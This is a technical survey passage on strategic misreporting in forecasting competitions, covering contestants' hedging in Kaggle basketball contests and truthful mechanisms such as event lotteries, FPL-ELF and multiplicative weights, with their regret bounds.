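A contestant whose only aim is to win should not be truthful under the usual scoring, as Aldous (2019) notes in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. He also writes that honesty is best in the long run, but there he is discussing a contestant's expected score. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, cite that remark when they describe as folklore the idea that the incentive to misreport disappears in a contest with many questions because luck averages out.

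Monroe and colleagues show that the folklore is false. In their counterexample one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and the others know nothing and believe 0.5 throughout. To simplify the notation, label the outcomes so that the informed forecaster gives every event the same probability $b>0.5$. If she reports $r$ on all of them and her rivals report 0.5, she has the lowest total loss exactly when the fraction of events that happen exceeds

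$$\frac{r+0.5}{2},$$

the point halfway between her report and theirs. Moving her report towards 0.5 lowers this hurdle. Suppose $b=0.6$ and there are 100 events. An honest report wins if at least 56 of them happen, which has probability about 0.82. Reporting 0.55 requires 53 and wins with probability about 0.94, and reporting 0.501 requires 51 and wins with probability about 0.97. Her expected score is worse in both cases, but she was far enough ahead to afford it.

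Monroe and colleagues prove that, with enough events, the informed forecaster does strictly better by reporting halfway between her belief and 0.5 than by making any nearly honest report, as long as her rivals are nearly honest. For every sequence of outcomes, the halfway report either beats all the rivals or comes closer to the outcomes than her nearly honest report would. So no equilibrium has everyone reporting nearly honestly, however many events there are. The equilibrium is known only for very small cases. In the smallest, with one event and one uninformed rival, the informed forecaster reports the more likely outcome with certainty and the rival picks 0 or 1 at random.

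The gain from hedging shrinks as the contest gets longer. With 1,000 events and $b=0.6$, the honest forecaster fails only about 7 times in 10,000, and reporting 0.55 lowers this to less than one in a million. Even a small downside to misreporting, such as the time it takes or the embarrassment of publishing a bad forecast, could outweigh that gain. However, the misreport itself does not shrink, and its size is what matters to an organiser who wants to use the forecasts.

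Two forecasters of similar skill report more honestly. If a forecaster's other reports are held fixed, her chance of winning is an S-shaped function of her score on one event, and the curve is nearly straight in the middle. There, raising her chance of winning is almost the same as raising her expected score, so a proper score makes her nearly honest. The Weighted-Score Update is truthful for myopic experts because the corresponding relation is exactly linear. Monroe and colleagues prove that every report stays within a distance of order $T^{-1/4}$ of the forecaster's belief if both forecasters think their chance of winning is roughly between 0.2 and 0.8 and are uncertain enough about the difference in their scores. This bound shrinks slowly, since halving it takes sixteen times as many events.

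The two forecasters also have to remain evenly matched. A fixed difference in skill adds to the expected gap between them in every round, while the random part of the gap grows only like $\sqrt T$, so in a long contest one of them ends up far ahead. With three or more contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, which is harder than beating any particular one. Monroe and colleagues expect even skilled contestants to exaggerate in that case, but they have no proof.

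### March basketball

The best-documented case of misreporting comes from March Machine Learning Mania, a yearly contest on the data-science competition website Kaggle. Entrants predict the results of the American college basketball tournament before it starts. From 2014 to 2018, Kaggle scored entrants by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to each actual result, which is also a proper loss.

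Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors. He told Kaggle afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish, which carried a prize. According to the blog page *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times and estimated a 15% chance of a top-five finish with his honest forecast and 25% with two optimised entries. Part of that gain probably comes from having a second entry, and both estimates depend on his model of his rivals, who did better in 2017 than the model had predicted. His employer, Battelle, reported in *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* that he put his chance of a top-three finish the next year at about 4%.

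Other entrants used cruder methods. One of the two winners of the 2014 contest estimated in a later post, *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*, that giving a single first-round upset a probability of 1 would have raised their chance of winning from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. He wrote that several teams that later reached the top five had done this. One of them finished third in 2016, then kept picking upsets and finished in the bottom 15 two years in a row. He and his partner decided against picking upsets, but they submitted two entries that differed only in the final. One entry gave a probability of 1 to the team from one side of the bracket, and the other entry did the same for the team from the other side. In his simulations, this roughly doubled their chance of winning.

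These are contestants' reports of their own tactics, and simulations of what the tactics gain. No one seems to have measured how far the forecasts in a real contest differ from what the contestants believe. That would be hard, because contestants rarely publish their honest forecasts, and an outsider can't tell deliberate exaggeration from overconfidence.

### How many events the rule needs

With honest reports, the highest-score rule is close to the best that any rule can do. Measure a forecaster's inaccuracy by the average squared distance between his beliefs and the true probabilities. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the contestants are honest and the events independent, then

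$$T\;\ge\;\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

events are enough for the winner to be within $\varepsilon$ of the most accurate contestant with probability at least $1-\delta$. The rule can fail only if the best contestant's total score falls short of its expected value by $T\varepsilon/2$ or someone else's exceeds its own by that much. Each of these has probability at most $e^{-T\varepsilon^2/2}$, and there are at most $N$ of them, so setting $Ne^{-T\varepsilon^2/2}=\delta$ gives the bound. No rule can improve on the order $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$, even with honest contestants.

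Because $N$ enters the bound only through its logarithm, adding contestants raises the required number of events only slightly, but detecting smaller differences in accuracy requires many more events. With 442 contestants and $\delta=0.05$, the bound requires about 1,800 events when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about 180,000 when $\varepsilon=0.01$. Frongillo and colleagues describe the 2017 Kaggle contest as having 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 binary events, which would be enough for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Entrants submitted 2,278 probabilities, one for every possible pairing of the 68 teams, but Kaggle scored only the 63 games that were played, as the 2014 winners explain in *Building an NCAA men's basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014). With 63 events, the bound for quadratic loss guarantees only $\varepsilon\approx0.54$, which is no guarantee at all, since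 a forecaster who always says 0.5 is never more than 0.25 from perfect. The 2014 winners estimated that even an entry with the exact probability of every game would have had at most a 50% chance of finishing in the top ten.

In contests of ordinary length, then, luck can make the rule fail even when no one is strategic. Aldous simulated 100 questions and 300 non-strategic contestants, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters make almost the same predictions and so get almost the same score, while the scores of less accurate ones vary more, and some of them score better by luck. If every true probability is 0.5, a perfect forecaster loses exactly 25 over 100 questions. A contestant who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random expects to lose 26, but beats the perfect forecaster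 about 15% of the time. With twenty such contestants, the chance that at least one does so is about 96%.

When Aldous made all the contestants less accurate, the better ones won more often, though less often than one might expect. His simulated contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. He also quotes research on the Good Judgment Project, whose top performers stayed as accurate over hundreds more questions after the organisers moved them into elite teams, so their high scores reflected some skill.

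Whether misreporting makes the choice of winner much worse is an open question, but Monroe and colleagues conjecture that it does not. They expect that, in some equilibrium, the highest-score rule still picks the best forecaster with high probability after a number of events of order $\ln(N/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, even though the experts' reports are far from their beliefs. If they are right, an organiser with enough events could still use the rule to choose whom to hire, but not to elicit honest forecasts. They add that the choice of winner might suffer more if experts spend time on strategy that they would otherwise spend on forecasting.

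## Event lotteries: truthful at every horizon, at a cost in regret

A strictly truthful contest has to choose its winner partly by chance. Witkowski and colleagues first published one in 2018 that still favours accurate forecasters. After each event, it holds a lottery for a single point, and experts who forecast that event well have better odds of winning. The expert with the most points at the end gets the prize.

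### One lottery per event

If there are $N$ experts and expert $i$ has loss $\ell_i$ on an event, he wins its point with probability

$$p_i=\frac1N\Big(1-\ell_i+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\ell_j\Big).$$

Each expert's chance of winning the point starts at $1/N$, rises if his loss is below the others' average, and falls if it is above. No chance is negative because losses lie between 0 and 1, and the chances sum to 1 because the adjustments cancel. Suppose three experts report 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 and the event happens. Their quadratic losses are 0.09, 0.36 and 0.25, so their chances are 0.405, 0.27 and 0.325.

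Kilgour and Gerchak had used the same subtraction in 2004 to pay competing forecasters. Each unit of an expert's own loss lowers his chance of being picked by $1/N$, whatever the outcome, and he cannot affect his rivals' losses. With a proper loss, he therefore does best to report his belief. Witkowski and colleagues study truthful rules that treat forecasters alike, respond smoothly to their reports and always favour the more accurate one. They prove that, for one event and two forecasters, no such rule picks the more accurate forecaster more often than this lottery does. They also prove that no such rule exists when accuracy means logarithmic loss, because that loss has no upper limit. Kaggle scored its basketball contest by logarithmic loss, so to use such a rule it would have had to change the score as well as how it chose the winner.

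With many events, the organiser could pick one event at random and give the prize to the winner of its lottery. Experts would be honest even if the events were related. But no one's chance in a single lottery exceeds $2/N$, so a perfect forecaster among 100 contestants would win at most 2% of the time, however many events the contest had. Counting points removes this limit. If the events are independent, the most accurate expert's chance of having the most points approaches 1 as the number of events grows. The 2018 paper calls the point-counting contest ELF, for event lotteries, and the longer version calls it I-ELF.

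The organiser can't reduce the luck by adding up the chances $p_i$ instead of the points. An expert's total would then depend only on how his total loss compares with the others', so the organiser would be back to the highest-score rule, and experts would again have a reason to gamble.

### Why honesty is optimal for every target round

The two experts in the example that defeats the Weighted-Score Update provide a test. With two experts, each one's chance of a point is $\frac12(1+d)$, where $d$ is his rival's loss minus his own. Expert 1 expects $d$ to be 0.09 in the first round and 0.36 in the second, so his chances of the two points are 0.545 and 0.68. Add a third round that is just like the second. He now needs two of the three points. He wins both later points with probability 0.4624, and then the first doesn't matter. The experts split the later points with probability $2\times0.68\times0.32=0.4352$,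 and then the first decides the contest. His chance of winning is therefore

$$0.4624+0.4352\,p_1 .$$

Under the Weighted-Score Update, the expert gained by moving his first report slightly towards his rival's. Here the same move raises his expected loss, which lowers $p_1$ and so his chance of winning.

The same reasoning works for any number of experts and rounds. Let $Q_k$ be expert $i$'s chance of finally winning if expert $k$ gets the point in round $t$. His overall chance is the sum of the $p_kQ_k$, and the part of it that contains his own loss is

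$$-\frac{\ell_i}{N}\Big(Q_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k\ne i}Q_k\Big).$$

The bracket is the value to him of getting the point himself rather than a rival getting it. It can't be negative, and it depends only on what happens in other rounds. If he regards the rounds as independent, it has the same value whether or not the event of round $t$ happens, so he wants to minimize his expected loss, which he does by reporting his belief. He also gains nothing by planning to make later reports depend on earlier outcomes, because honesty is best in the last round whatever has happened before, and therefore also in the round before that, and so on back to the current one.

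Nothing in this argument depends on when the contest ends, so the lottery is truthful for every forward-looking expert.

The Weighted-Score Update multiplies the rounds together, so a round can leave an expert with any of a continuous range of weights, and his prospects are a curved function of his weight. In the lottery, a round has only $N$ possible results, one for each expert who might get the point, and an expert's report changes only their probabilities. His expected value is therefore linear in those probabilities, however uneven the values of the results are. Researchers had already used lotteries to elicit beliefs from people whose attitude to risk they didn't know. Witkowski and colleagues point out that their contest doesn't require knowing it either, since every contestant prefers a higher chance of the prize.

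Strict truthfulness has one exception. If an expert is certain to win two of three points against a single rival, his report on the remaining event has no effect on the prize. This can happen only if he expects to be exactly right and his rival to be completely wrong. Scaling the losses to stay slightly below 1 removes the problem, because every expert then has some chance of winning every point.

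### What the expert has to believe

The point-counting contest relies on an assumption that Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence. Each expert has a joint belief about the outcome and his rivals' reports in each round, and he treats these pairs as independent across rounds. Within a round, he may believe almost anything. For example, an expert who thinks a rival always knows the answer will still report his own belief, because the formula adds the rival's loss to his own and never multiplies the two. In an example in the paper's appendix, mechanisms that are truthful only for fixed rival reports encourage misreporting when an expert thinks his rivals know something he doesn't.

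Komiyama and colleagues explain why the rounds have to be independent. Suppose an expert has one rival, who will report 1 in the first round, and he himself gives that event probability 0.5. He also thinks that the first round will reveal how good the rival is. If the event happens, the rival will probably beat him in every later round, and the first point would raise his chance of winning by only 0.1. If the event doesn't happen, the rival will probably keep failing, and the first point would raise it by 0.4. He now cares four times as much about his loss in the case where the event doesn't happen. His best report is

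$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.4}=0.2,$$

although he believes 0.5.

Beliefs that link the rounds are common. A forecaster holds them if he watches a rival for a few weeks and concludes that the rival's model is good or bad, or if he predicts several elections that may all be subject to the same polling error. The version that picks a single event at random stays truthful in these cases, but it gives no contestant more than a $2/N$ chance of winning.

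### How many events a lottery contest needs

Counting points makes the best expert the likely winner only after a very long time. Suppose a perfect forecaster competes with 999 others who always say 0.5. Under the highest-score rule, she would win after one event. In the lottery contest, she wins each point with probability 0.00125, and each rival with probability just under 0.001. After 1,000 events, she has 1.25 points on average, while the luckiest of her rivals typically has five or six. Her chance of having at least five is below 1%.

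To see how many events are enough, suppose that on every event the best expert's expected loss is lower than each rival's by $g$. She wins each point with probability $(1+g)/N$ and any given rival wins it with probability at most $1/N$. A standard exponential bound shows that, after $T$ events, the chance that this rival has at least as many points as she does is at most

$$e^{-T(\sqrt{1+g}-1)^2/N}.$$

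Adding this up over all the rivals, she wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$T\;\ge\;\frac{N\ln(N/\delta)}{(\sqrt{1+g}-1)^2}\;\approx\;\frac{4N\ln(N/\delta)}{g^2}.$$

With 100 experts, $g=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 319,000 events, while the corresponding bound for the highest-score rule with honest contestants is 1,520. The ratio is roughly $2N$ because each lottery gives a point to only one of the $N$ experts, and the organiser learns nothing from it about how the others compare with each other.

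Frongillo and colleagues prove that, with $N$ forecasters, order $N\log N$ events are necessary and sufficient for the lottery contest to select a nearly optimal forecaster with high probability, compared with order $\log N$ for the highest-score rule with honest contestants. A contest with a few forecasters and thousands of questions could therefore use the lottery, but the 2017 Kaggle tournament, with 442 entrants and 63 games, could not have.

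### From a contest to a learner

Freeman and colleagues turned the contest into an online algorithm using a method that works for any contest rule. Before each round, the learner runs the contest on all the rounds so far and follows the winner, so an expert's weight is his chance of winning that contest. Because the lottery contest is truthful whenever it stops, the algorithm built from it is truthful for every forward-looking expert with independent beliefs, but it can have very high regret.

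The failure occurs when the lotteries are no longer random. If one of two experts loses 1 and the other loses 0, the second is certain to win the point under the formula. If every round is like this, the learner follows whichever expert has done better so far. Online learning researchers call this rule Follow the Leader and have long known that it fails on some loss sequences. Komiyama and colleagues give an example in which expert 1 loses 1 in odd rounds, expert 2 loses 1 in even rounds, and each loses 0 otherwise.

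1. In round 1 the experts are tied, so the learner picks at random and expects to lose $\frac12$. Expert 2 gets the point.
2. In round 2 the learner follows expert 2, who now loses 1. Expert 1 gets the point, and the experts are tied again.
3. The same two rounds repeat until the end.

The learner loses $\frac34T$ in expectation and each expert loses $\frac12T$, so the regret is $T/4$, or 0.25 per round however large $T$ is.

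ELF-X, the variant that Freeman and colleagues proposed, makes a small change to the odds. It compares each expert with the average loss of all $N$ experts, himself included:

$$p_i=\frac1N\Big(1-\ell_i+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\ell_j\Big).$$

This is also the payout in the wagering mechanism behind the Weighted-Score Update if every expert stakes $1/N$. An expert's own loss now counts slightly less because it also raises the average. With losses of 1 and 0, the experts' chances of getting the point become $\frac14$ and $\frac34$, so the worse expert still sometimes gets it. In the alternating sequence, these random wins soon obscure which expert's turn it is to be ahead. A calculation for that sequence gives the learner a regret of about $0.23\sqrt T$, which is 23 over 10,000 rounds instead of 2,500.

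Honesty remains optimal by the same argument as before. Freeman and colleagues could not prove that ELF-X has no regret on every sequence, so they tested it.

### The football test

The data came from a FiveThirtyEight game in which the public forecast the results of National Football League matches. Each season had 267 matches. In 2018–19, 302 of the 15,702 participants forecast every match, and in 2019–20, 375 of 15,140 did. For each group size, the experimenters drew ten random groups from those who had forecast every match and ran each algorithm 50 times on each group with quadratic loss.

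ELF-X's regret per round appeared to shrink over the season, most clearly with five experts. It was higher than the Weighted-Score Update's, and the gap was largest with many experts. This is expected because the lottery is slow, and when a large group shares 267 points, most experts have only a few. The Weighted-Score Update did almost exactly as well as multiplicative weights. The results for the second season were similar.

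Both algorithms processed the same recorded forecasts, so the test compares their regret but doesn't show how people would have reported to each algorithm. The forecasts came from a game with a public leaderboard, which gave players a reason to exaggerate, and the test measures regret only against the forecasts they reported.

In a longer simulation with 50 experts and 2,500 rounds, the events had probability 0.4 in the first half and 0.6 in the second. The experts' beliefs were random, with one group leaning low, one leaning high and one spread over the whole range. The lottery algorithm again did worse than the others in the first half. After the switch it briefly did better, which Freeman and colleagues attribute to its having been slower to commit to the group that did well at first.

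When the learners averaged the experts' reports instead of following one expert, ELF-X had the lowest regret. The paper gives no theoretical explanation. One likely reason is that the plain average of all the reports was near 0.5, only 0.1 from the true probability in either half, so a learner could do well while barely changing its weights. This may not hold outside this simulation.

### FPL-ELF, step by step

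In February 2025, Komiyama and colleagues published FPL-ELF and proved that a lottery algorithm can have no regret. FPL stands for Follow the Perturbed Leader, an old family of algorithms that add random noise to each expert's total loss and follow the expert with the lowest result. In FPL-ELF, the noise comes from the lotteries. The algorithm hands out penalty points instead of prizes, and before each round $t$ the learner does the following.

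1. For each past round $s$, it picks one expert uniformly at random, the candidate for that round.
2. It gives the candidate a penalty point with probability $\frac12+\frac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is his loss in round $s$. Nobody else gets a point for that round.
3. It adds up each expert's points and follows the expert with the fewest, breaking ties at random.
4. After the round, it throws all the points away, and before the next round it draws new ones for the whole history.

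A candidate gets a penalty point with probability $\frac12$ if they were exactly right and $\frac34$ if they were completely wrong. With ten experts, an expert averages 5 points over 100 rounds if they are always right and 7.5 if they are always wrong. This probability never gets close to 0 or 1, so the collapse into Follow the Leader can't happen.

Each round has three kinds of result for an expert: he gets a penalty, a rival gets one, or nobody does. His own report affects only how likely he is to get a penalty instead of nobody getting one. Let $c_0$ be his chance of ending with the fewest points if nobody gets the point for round $t$, and $c_1$ his chance if he gets it. Each unit of loss then costs him

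$$\frac{1}{4N}(c_0-c_1)$$

in probability of selection. Belief independence makes this number the same for both outcomes, so he minimises his expected loss by reporting his belief. The paper also proves that $c_0$ is always strictly larger than $c_1$, which makes the honest report the only optimal one.

The penalty for a dishonest report can still be very small. Suppose two equally good experts each have an expected loss of 0.25, and the target is 1,000 rounds away. If one of them reports 0.1 away from his belief in a single round, his expected loss in that round rises by 0.01 and his chance of a penalty point by 0.00125. One point decides the contest with probability of about 0.017, so his chance of selection falls by only about 0.00002. Doing this in all 1,000 rounds would lower his chance of selection by about two percentage points. Exact truthfulness means that an expert can't raise his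 chance of selection by misreporting, but it does little to counter other motives, such as wanting to publish a striking forecast.

### Why the learner redraws past points, and why only one expert is at risk

The proof of strict truthfulness depends on redrawing the whole history every round. Suppose the learner kept its points, and an expert found out that he was 20 penalty points behind the leader with five rounds left. Each round awards at most one point, so he could no longer catch up and would lose nothing by reporting at random. If the learner draws new points every time, every expert can still win. There is always some chance that the new draws leave everyone level on the other rounds, so that the point for the current round decides the winner. Komiyama and colleagues note that the learner probably needs to redraw only the penalty points, not the candidates.

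The learner sees every expert's loss, but using a single candidate per round discards most of that information. Letting every expert draw his own penalty point with probability $\frac12+\frac14\ell$ in every round would remove the factor $\sqrt N$ from the regret bound if the experts were not strategic. When they are strategic, it breaks truthfulness, as Komiyama and colleagues prove with two experts and two rounds.

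In their example, an expert believes that both events have probability 0.5. His rival will report 1 in the first round and will get the second round exactly right. Under quadratic loss, the expert's chance of being selected after the second round is 0.859 if he is one point ahead after the first round, 0.469 if he is level and 0.109 if he is one point behind. Moving from level to ahead raises this chance by 0.391, but moving from behind to level raises it by only 0.359.

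Avoiding a penalty in the first round puts the expert ahead if the rival gets one, but only keeps him level if the rival doesn't. The rival reported 1, so he is more likely to get a penalty if the event doesn't happen. On average, avoiding a penalty is therefore worth 0.383 to the expert if the event doesn't happen and 0.375 if it does. The expert gives slightly more weight to the event not happening and reports 0.495 instead of 0.5.

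The shift is small, but it comes from the structure of the draws. When both experts can get a point in the same round, the formula for an expert's chance of selection includes the product of their losses, which both depend on the same outcome. This product doesn't appear when only one expert can get a point in each round.

### The regret, and what truthfulness costs

Komiyama and colleagues prove that the expected regret of FPL-ELF is at most of order

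$$\sqrt{TN}\,\log T$$

when $T\ge N$, the experts satisfy belief independence, and the outcomes and all the experts' beliefs are fixed before the first round. Because the experts are honest, this is also a bound on belief regret. If experts need no incentives, the best possible rate is $\sqrt{T\log N}$. Leaving out the factor $\log T$, which the paper considers an artefact of the proof, truthfulness at every horizon costs a factor of about $\sqrt{N/\ln N}$. That is 2 with ten experts, 5 with a hundred and 12 with a thousand.

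The factor comes from the noise in the lottery. Let $W$ be 1 if an expert gets a penalty point in a round and 0 otherwise. The average of $4NW-2$ is the expert's loss, so the points measure losses, but very roughly. With ten experts, the measurement of a loss between 0 and 1 is either $-2$ or 38. Its variance is proportional to $N$, and over $T$ rounds the errors add up to order $\sqrt{TN}$.

Regret also depends on how often the leader changes. To count the changes, the proof replaces FPL-ELF with a version that draws each round's point once and keeps it. If the losses are fixed in advance, the two versions follow each expert with the same probability in any given round, so they have the same expected regret. This step requires honest experts, because a strategic expert's losses would depend on the algorithm's past actions.

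In the version that keeps its points, a leader can lose his place only in a round in which he is the candidate, which happens with probability $1/N$, and only if some rival is within a point of him. After $t$ rounds, the probability that a rival is this close is of order $\sqrt{N/t}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the lotteries awarded prizes instead of penalties, a leader could lose his place whenever a rival was the candidate, which happens in almost every round when there are many experts. Komiyama and colleagues found the switch to penalties essential to their analysis.

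The constants in the bound are large. One of its terms is $16\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, which exceeds $T$ until $T$ reaches $256\,N\ln N$. That is about 2,060 rounds with five experts and about 118,000 with a hundred, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a football season of 267 games. The actual regret may be much lower than the bound, as ELF-X's was in the football test.

The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that every algorithm with this kind of exact truthfulness has regret of order at least $\sqrt{TN}$. Its evidence is that the natural ways of using more than one expert's loss per round fail. It works out only the case of separate draws, which rules out one design, so a cleverer one might still succeed. If the conjecture is true, the extra regret comes entirely from experts who look beyond the next round, because the Weighted-Score Update is exactly truthful for myopic experts and has regret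 of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$. An algorithm can also avoid the factor $\sqrt N$ by accepting reports that are close to the experts' beliefs instead of equal to them.

### When the learner hears only one expert

Under bandit feedback, the learner observes only the loss of the expert it followed, so it can't hold a lottery on every past round. The bandit version of FPL-ELF therefore explores in each round with a small probability $\varepsilon$, following an expert chosen uniformly at random and recording that expert's loss. In all other rounds, it runs the penalty lottery on the recorded rounds only and follows the expert with the fewest points. The candidate for each recorded round is the expert the learner followed in that round.

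Exploring adds at most about $\varepsilon T$ to the regret. Recording only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rounds increases the noise, which adds roughly $\sqrt{TN/\varepsilon}$. The two terms are equal at $\varepsilon=(N/T)^{1/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}\log T$. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the learner explores in about 1,000 rounds and records each expert about 100 times. Without constants and logarithms, the regret is about 1,000, compared with about 316 for the best bandit algorithms that ignore incentives.

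Komiyama and colleagues describe this as the first no-regret result for forward-looking experts under bandit feedback, even among algorithms that are only approximately truthful. Honesty is strictly best even if experts know which past rounds the learner recorded. But an expert must not know whether the current round will be recorded, because a report in an unrecorded round doesn't affect later selections. An expert whom the learner follows most of the time will think it unlikely that any particular round is recorded. In the example above, if his weight in the ordinary rounds is 0.9, a round in which the learner follows him has only about a 1.2% chance of being an exploration round.

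The learner can do much better if it can hear a second expert in each round. It follows one expert as usual and pays another, chosen at random, only for his report. The randomly chosen expert permanently remains that round's candidate, and the learner redraws only the penalty points. The regret then returns to order $\sqrt{TN}\log T$, the same as with full information. An agency that pays a fixed fee per report pays two fees per event instead of one.

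## Multiplicative weights with a small learning rate: nearly truthful at every horizon

A learner can avoid the lottery's factor of $\sqrt N$ if it accepts reports that are slightly off. The algorithm it needs is multiplicative weights in its exponential form, which selects expert $i$ with probability

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\eta Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta Q_j}},$$

where $Q_i$ is his total score so far and the score for a round is 1 minus his quadratic loss. In 2021, Frongillo and colleagues proved that when $\eta$ is small, no expert has a reason to move his report far from his belief, whichever later rounds he cares about. This gave the first no-regret guarantee for forward-looking experts, four years before FPL-ELF.

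The rule is not exactly truthful, even for a myopic expert. The example from Freeman and colleagues, in which an expert believes 0.5 and all his rivals report 0, also shows this for the exponential version. With ten experts, equal starting weights and $\eta=0.1$, his best report is about 0.521, which raises his expected weight in the next round by about 0.000004 compared with reporting 0.5.

### The best report for one round

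An expert's weight is an S-shaped function of his total score $Q_i$. One round changes $Q_i$ by at most 1, so it changes $\eta Q_i$ by at most $\eta$, and the curve is almost straight over that range. With $\eta=0.0048$, a full extra point raises an expert's weight from 0.1 to about 0.1004, and the slope of the curve changes by only 0.4%. If the slope were constant and did not depend on the outcome, maximising expected weight would be the same as maximising expected score, and he would report his belief.

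To find his best report, fix everything except his report $r$ in one round. Let $w$ be his weight after the round. Each extra point of score raises $w$ at the rate $\eta\,w(1-w)$. Write $s_1$ for the value of $w(1-w)$ if the event happens and $s_0$ for its value if it doesn't. Raising $r$ a little increases his score at the rate $2(1-r)$ in the first case and decreases it at the rate $2r$ in the second. With belief $b$, the gain and the loss balance when $b\,s_1(1-r)=(1-b)\,s_0\,r$, which gives

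$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

The expert multiplies his believed odds by $s_1/s_0$, so how far he misreports depends on how far that ratio is from 1. Frongillo and colleagues show that the ratio lies between $e^{-3\eta}$ and $e^{3\eta}$, and conclude that the best report is within $4\eta$ of the belief when $\eta < \frac14$.

A direct calculation gives a narrower band. The logarithm of the expert's odds of selection, $w/(1-w)$, is

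$$\eta Q_i-\ln\sum_{j\ne i}e^{\eta Q_j}.$$

Changing the outcome of the round moves each of these two terms by at most $\eta$, so the log odds move by at most $2\eta$. A move of $k$ in the log odds changes $w(1-w)$ by at most a factor of $e^{k}$, so the ratio $s_1/s_0$ lies between $e^{-2\eta}$ and $e^{2\eta}$. Multiplying the odds by $e^{2\eta}$ shifts a probability by less than $\eta/2$, with the largest shift near one half. The best report is therefore within $\eta/2$ of the belief.

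The same calculation gives the direction of the misreport. For small $\eta$,

$$r-b\;\approx\;2\eta\,b(1-b)(1-2w)(b-a),$$

where $a$ is the average of the rivals' reports, weighted by their chances of selection. An expert with less than half the weight exaggerates his disagreement with his rivals, and one with more than half moves towards them. Contestants in a winner-take-all contest have the same two incentives, but here both are proportional to $\eta$. In the example with ten experts the formula gives a shift of 0.02.

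Alice, the forecaster who believed 0.5 while her two rivals reported 0.9 and 0.1, could win a one-event contest only by exaggerating her forecast. Under multiplicative weights with $\eta=0.1$, an honest report gives her a 33.7% chance of selection, and reporting 0.91 lowers it to 33.3%. Honesty is exactly optimal for her because her rivals' reports are symmetric around her belief.

### Every later round at once

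A forward-looking expert has to consider how this round's report affects his weight in some later round $s$, without knowing the outcomes of the rounds in between. The calculation above applies for any fixed outcomes of the other rounds before $s$, any fixed plan for his own other reports and any fixed reports by his rivals, because his weight depends on total scores and not on the order of the rounds. Once his current report is outside the band, moving it further from his belief therefore lowers his weight in round $s$.

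This is true for every sequence of outcomes, so it is true on average. The expert regards the events as independent, so his probability for the current event is $b$ in every sequence. Moving a report from outside the band to its edge then raises his expected weight in round $s$, whatever his rivals report. The same is true of every other later round, and so of any sum of the later weights with non-negative multipliers. Every report outside the band is therefore strictly dominated for myopic, discounting, total-selection and final-selection experts, including, as before, those whose priorities change from round to round.

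Exact truthfulness requires the same report to be best for every target round, but near truthfulness only requires the best reports to lie in one band around the expert's belief. Take the ten experts again, with $\eta=0.1$, rivals who always report 0, and an expert who believes 0.5 in the first round. If he cares only about the next round, he reports 0.521. If he cares only about his weight 100 rounds later and is certain that every event in between will happen, he expects to have almost all the weight by then, and his best first report is about 0.476. An expert who cares about both rounds reports something between these two numbers, which are both within 0.05 of his belief.

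In the long contests, the informed forecaster believed the probability was 0.6, her rivals reported 0.5, and with 100 events she did much better by reporting 0.55 or less. Under multiplicative weights with $\eta=0.1$, her best report is within about 0.005 of 0.6, however many events the contest has.

Frongillo and colleagues call a rule approximately truthful when any report beyond a stated distance from the expert's belief is strictly dominated. A learner relying on such a rule only has to assume that experts avoid reports that are worse in every case, not that they reach an equilibrium or guess correctly what their rivals will do.

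### Regret against the experts' beliefs

A band around the beliefs is enough to bound belief regret. The proof by Frongillo and colleagues adds two costs.

1. Measured against the experts' reports, the regret of multiplicative weights is at most $2\eta T+\ln N/\eta$, by a standard result.
2. Each report is within $4\eta$ of the belief, and moving a report changes its quadratic loss by at most twice the distance. The best expert's beliefs can therefore beat his reports by at most $8\eta$ per round, or $8\eta T$ in total.

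Belief regret is at most $10\eta T+\ln N/\eta$. The two terms are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{\ln N/(10T)}$, which gives

$$2\sqrt{10\,T\ln N}.$$

With $T=10{,}000$ and $N=10$, the learning rate is about 0.0048, every undominated report is within about 0.019 of the belief, and belief regret is at most about 960, or 0.096 per round. The bound for multiplicative weights with honest experts was 303, so strategic behaviour raises the bound by a factor of about 3.2, which doesn't grow with the number of experts or rounds.

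With the narrower band of $\eta/2$, the second contribution to the bound falls from $8\eta T$ to $\eta T$. The bound becomes $2\sqrt{3T\ln N}$, which is about 526 in the same example, where $\eta\approx0.0088$ and misreports are at most 0.0044.

With a learning rate small enough to keep experts nearly honest, the learner gives up the regret of order $\ln N$ that Hedge achieves under quadratic loss. That regret requires a learning rate that stays constant as $T$ grows, such as $\eta=\frac12$. At that rate, a myopic expert with very little weight who believes 0.57, and whose rivals all report 0, does best to report about 0.73. The misreports do not shrink in longer games, so this proof no longer gives a useful bound on belief regret. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) lists an incentive-compatible algorithm with regret of order $\ln N$ as an open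 problem, as Freeman and colleagues had done three years earlier.

### Choosing one winner

An organiser can also run the rule once, after the last event, and use the probabilities $\pi_i$ to draw a single winner. Frongillo and colleagues prove that with $\eta=\varepsilon/40$ the winner is within $\varepsilon$ of the most accurate contestant, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of events is at least

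$$\frac{200\ln(2N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Accuracy here means the accuracy of beliefs. The winner may be less accurate than the best contestant for five reasons, and the proof allows each to contribute at most $\varepsilon/5$ to the gap. The best contestant may misreport or be unlucky, the winner may misreport or be lucky, and the draw may pick someone who doesn't have the highest score.

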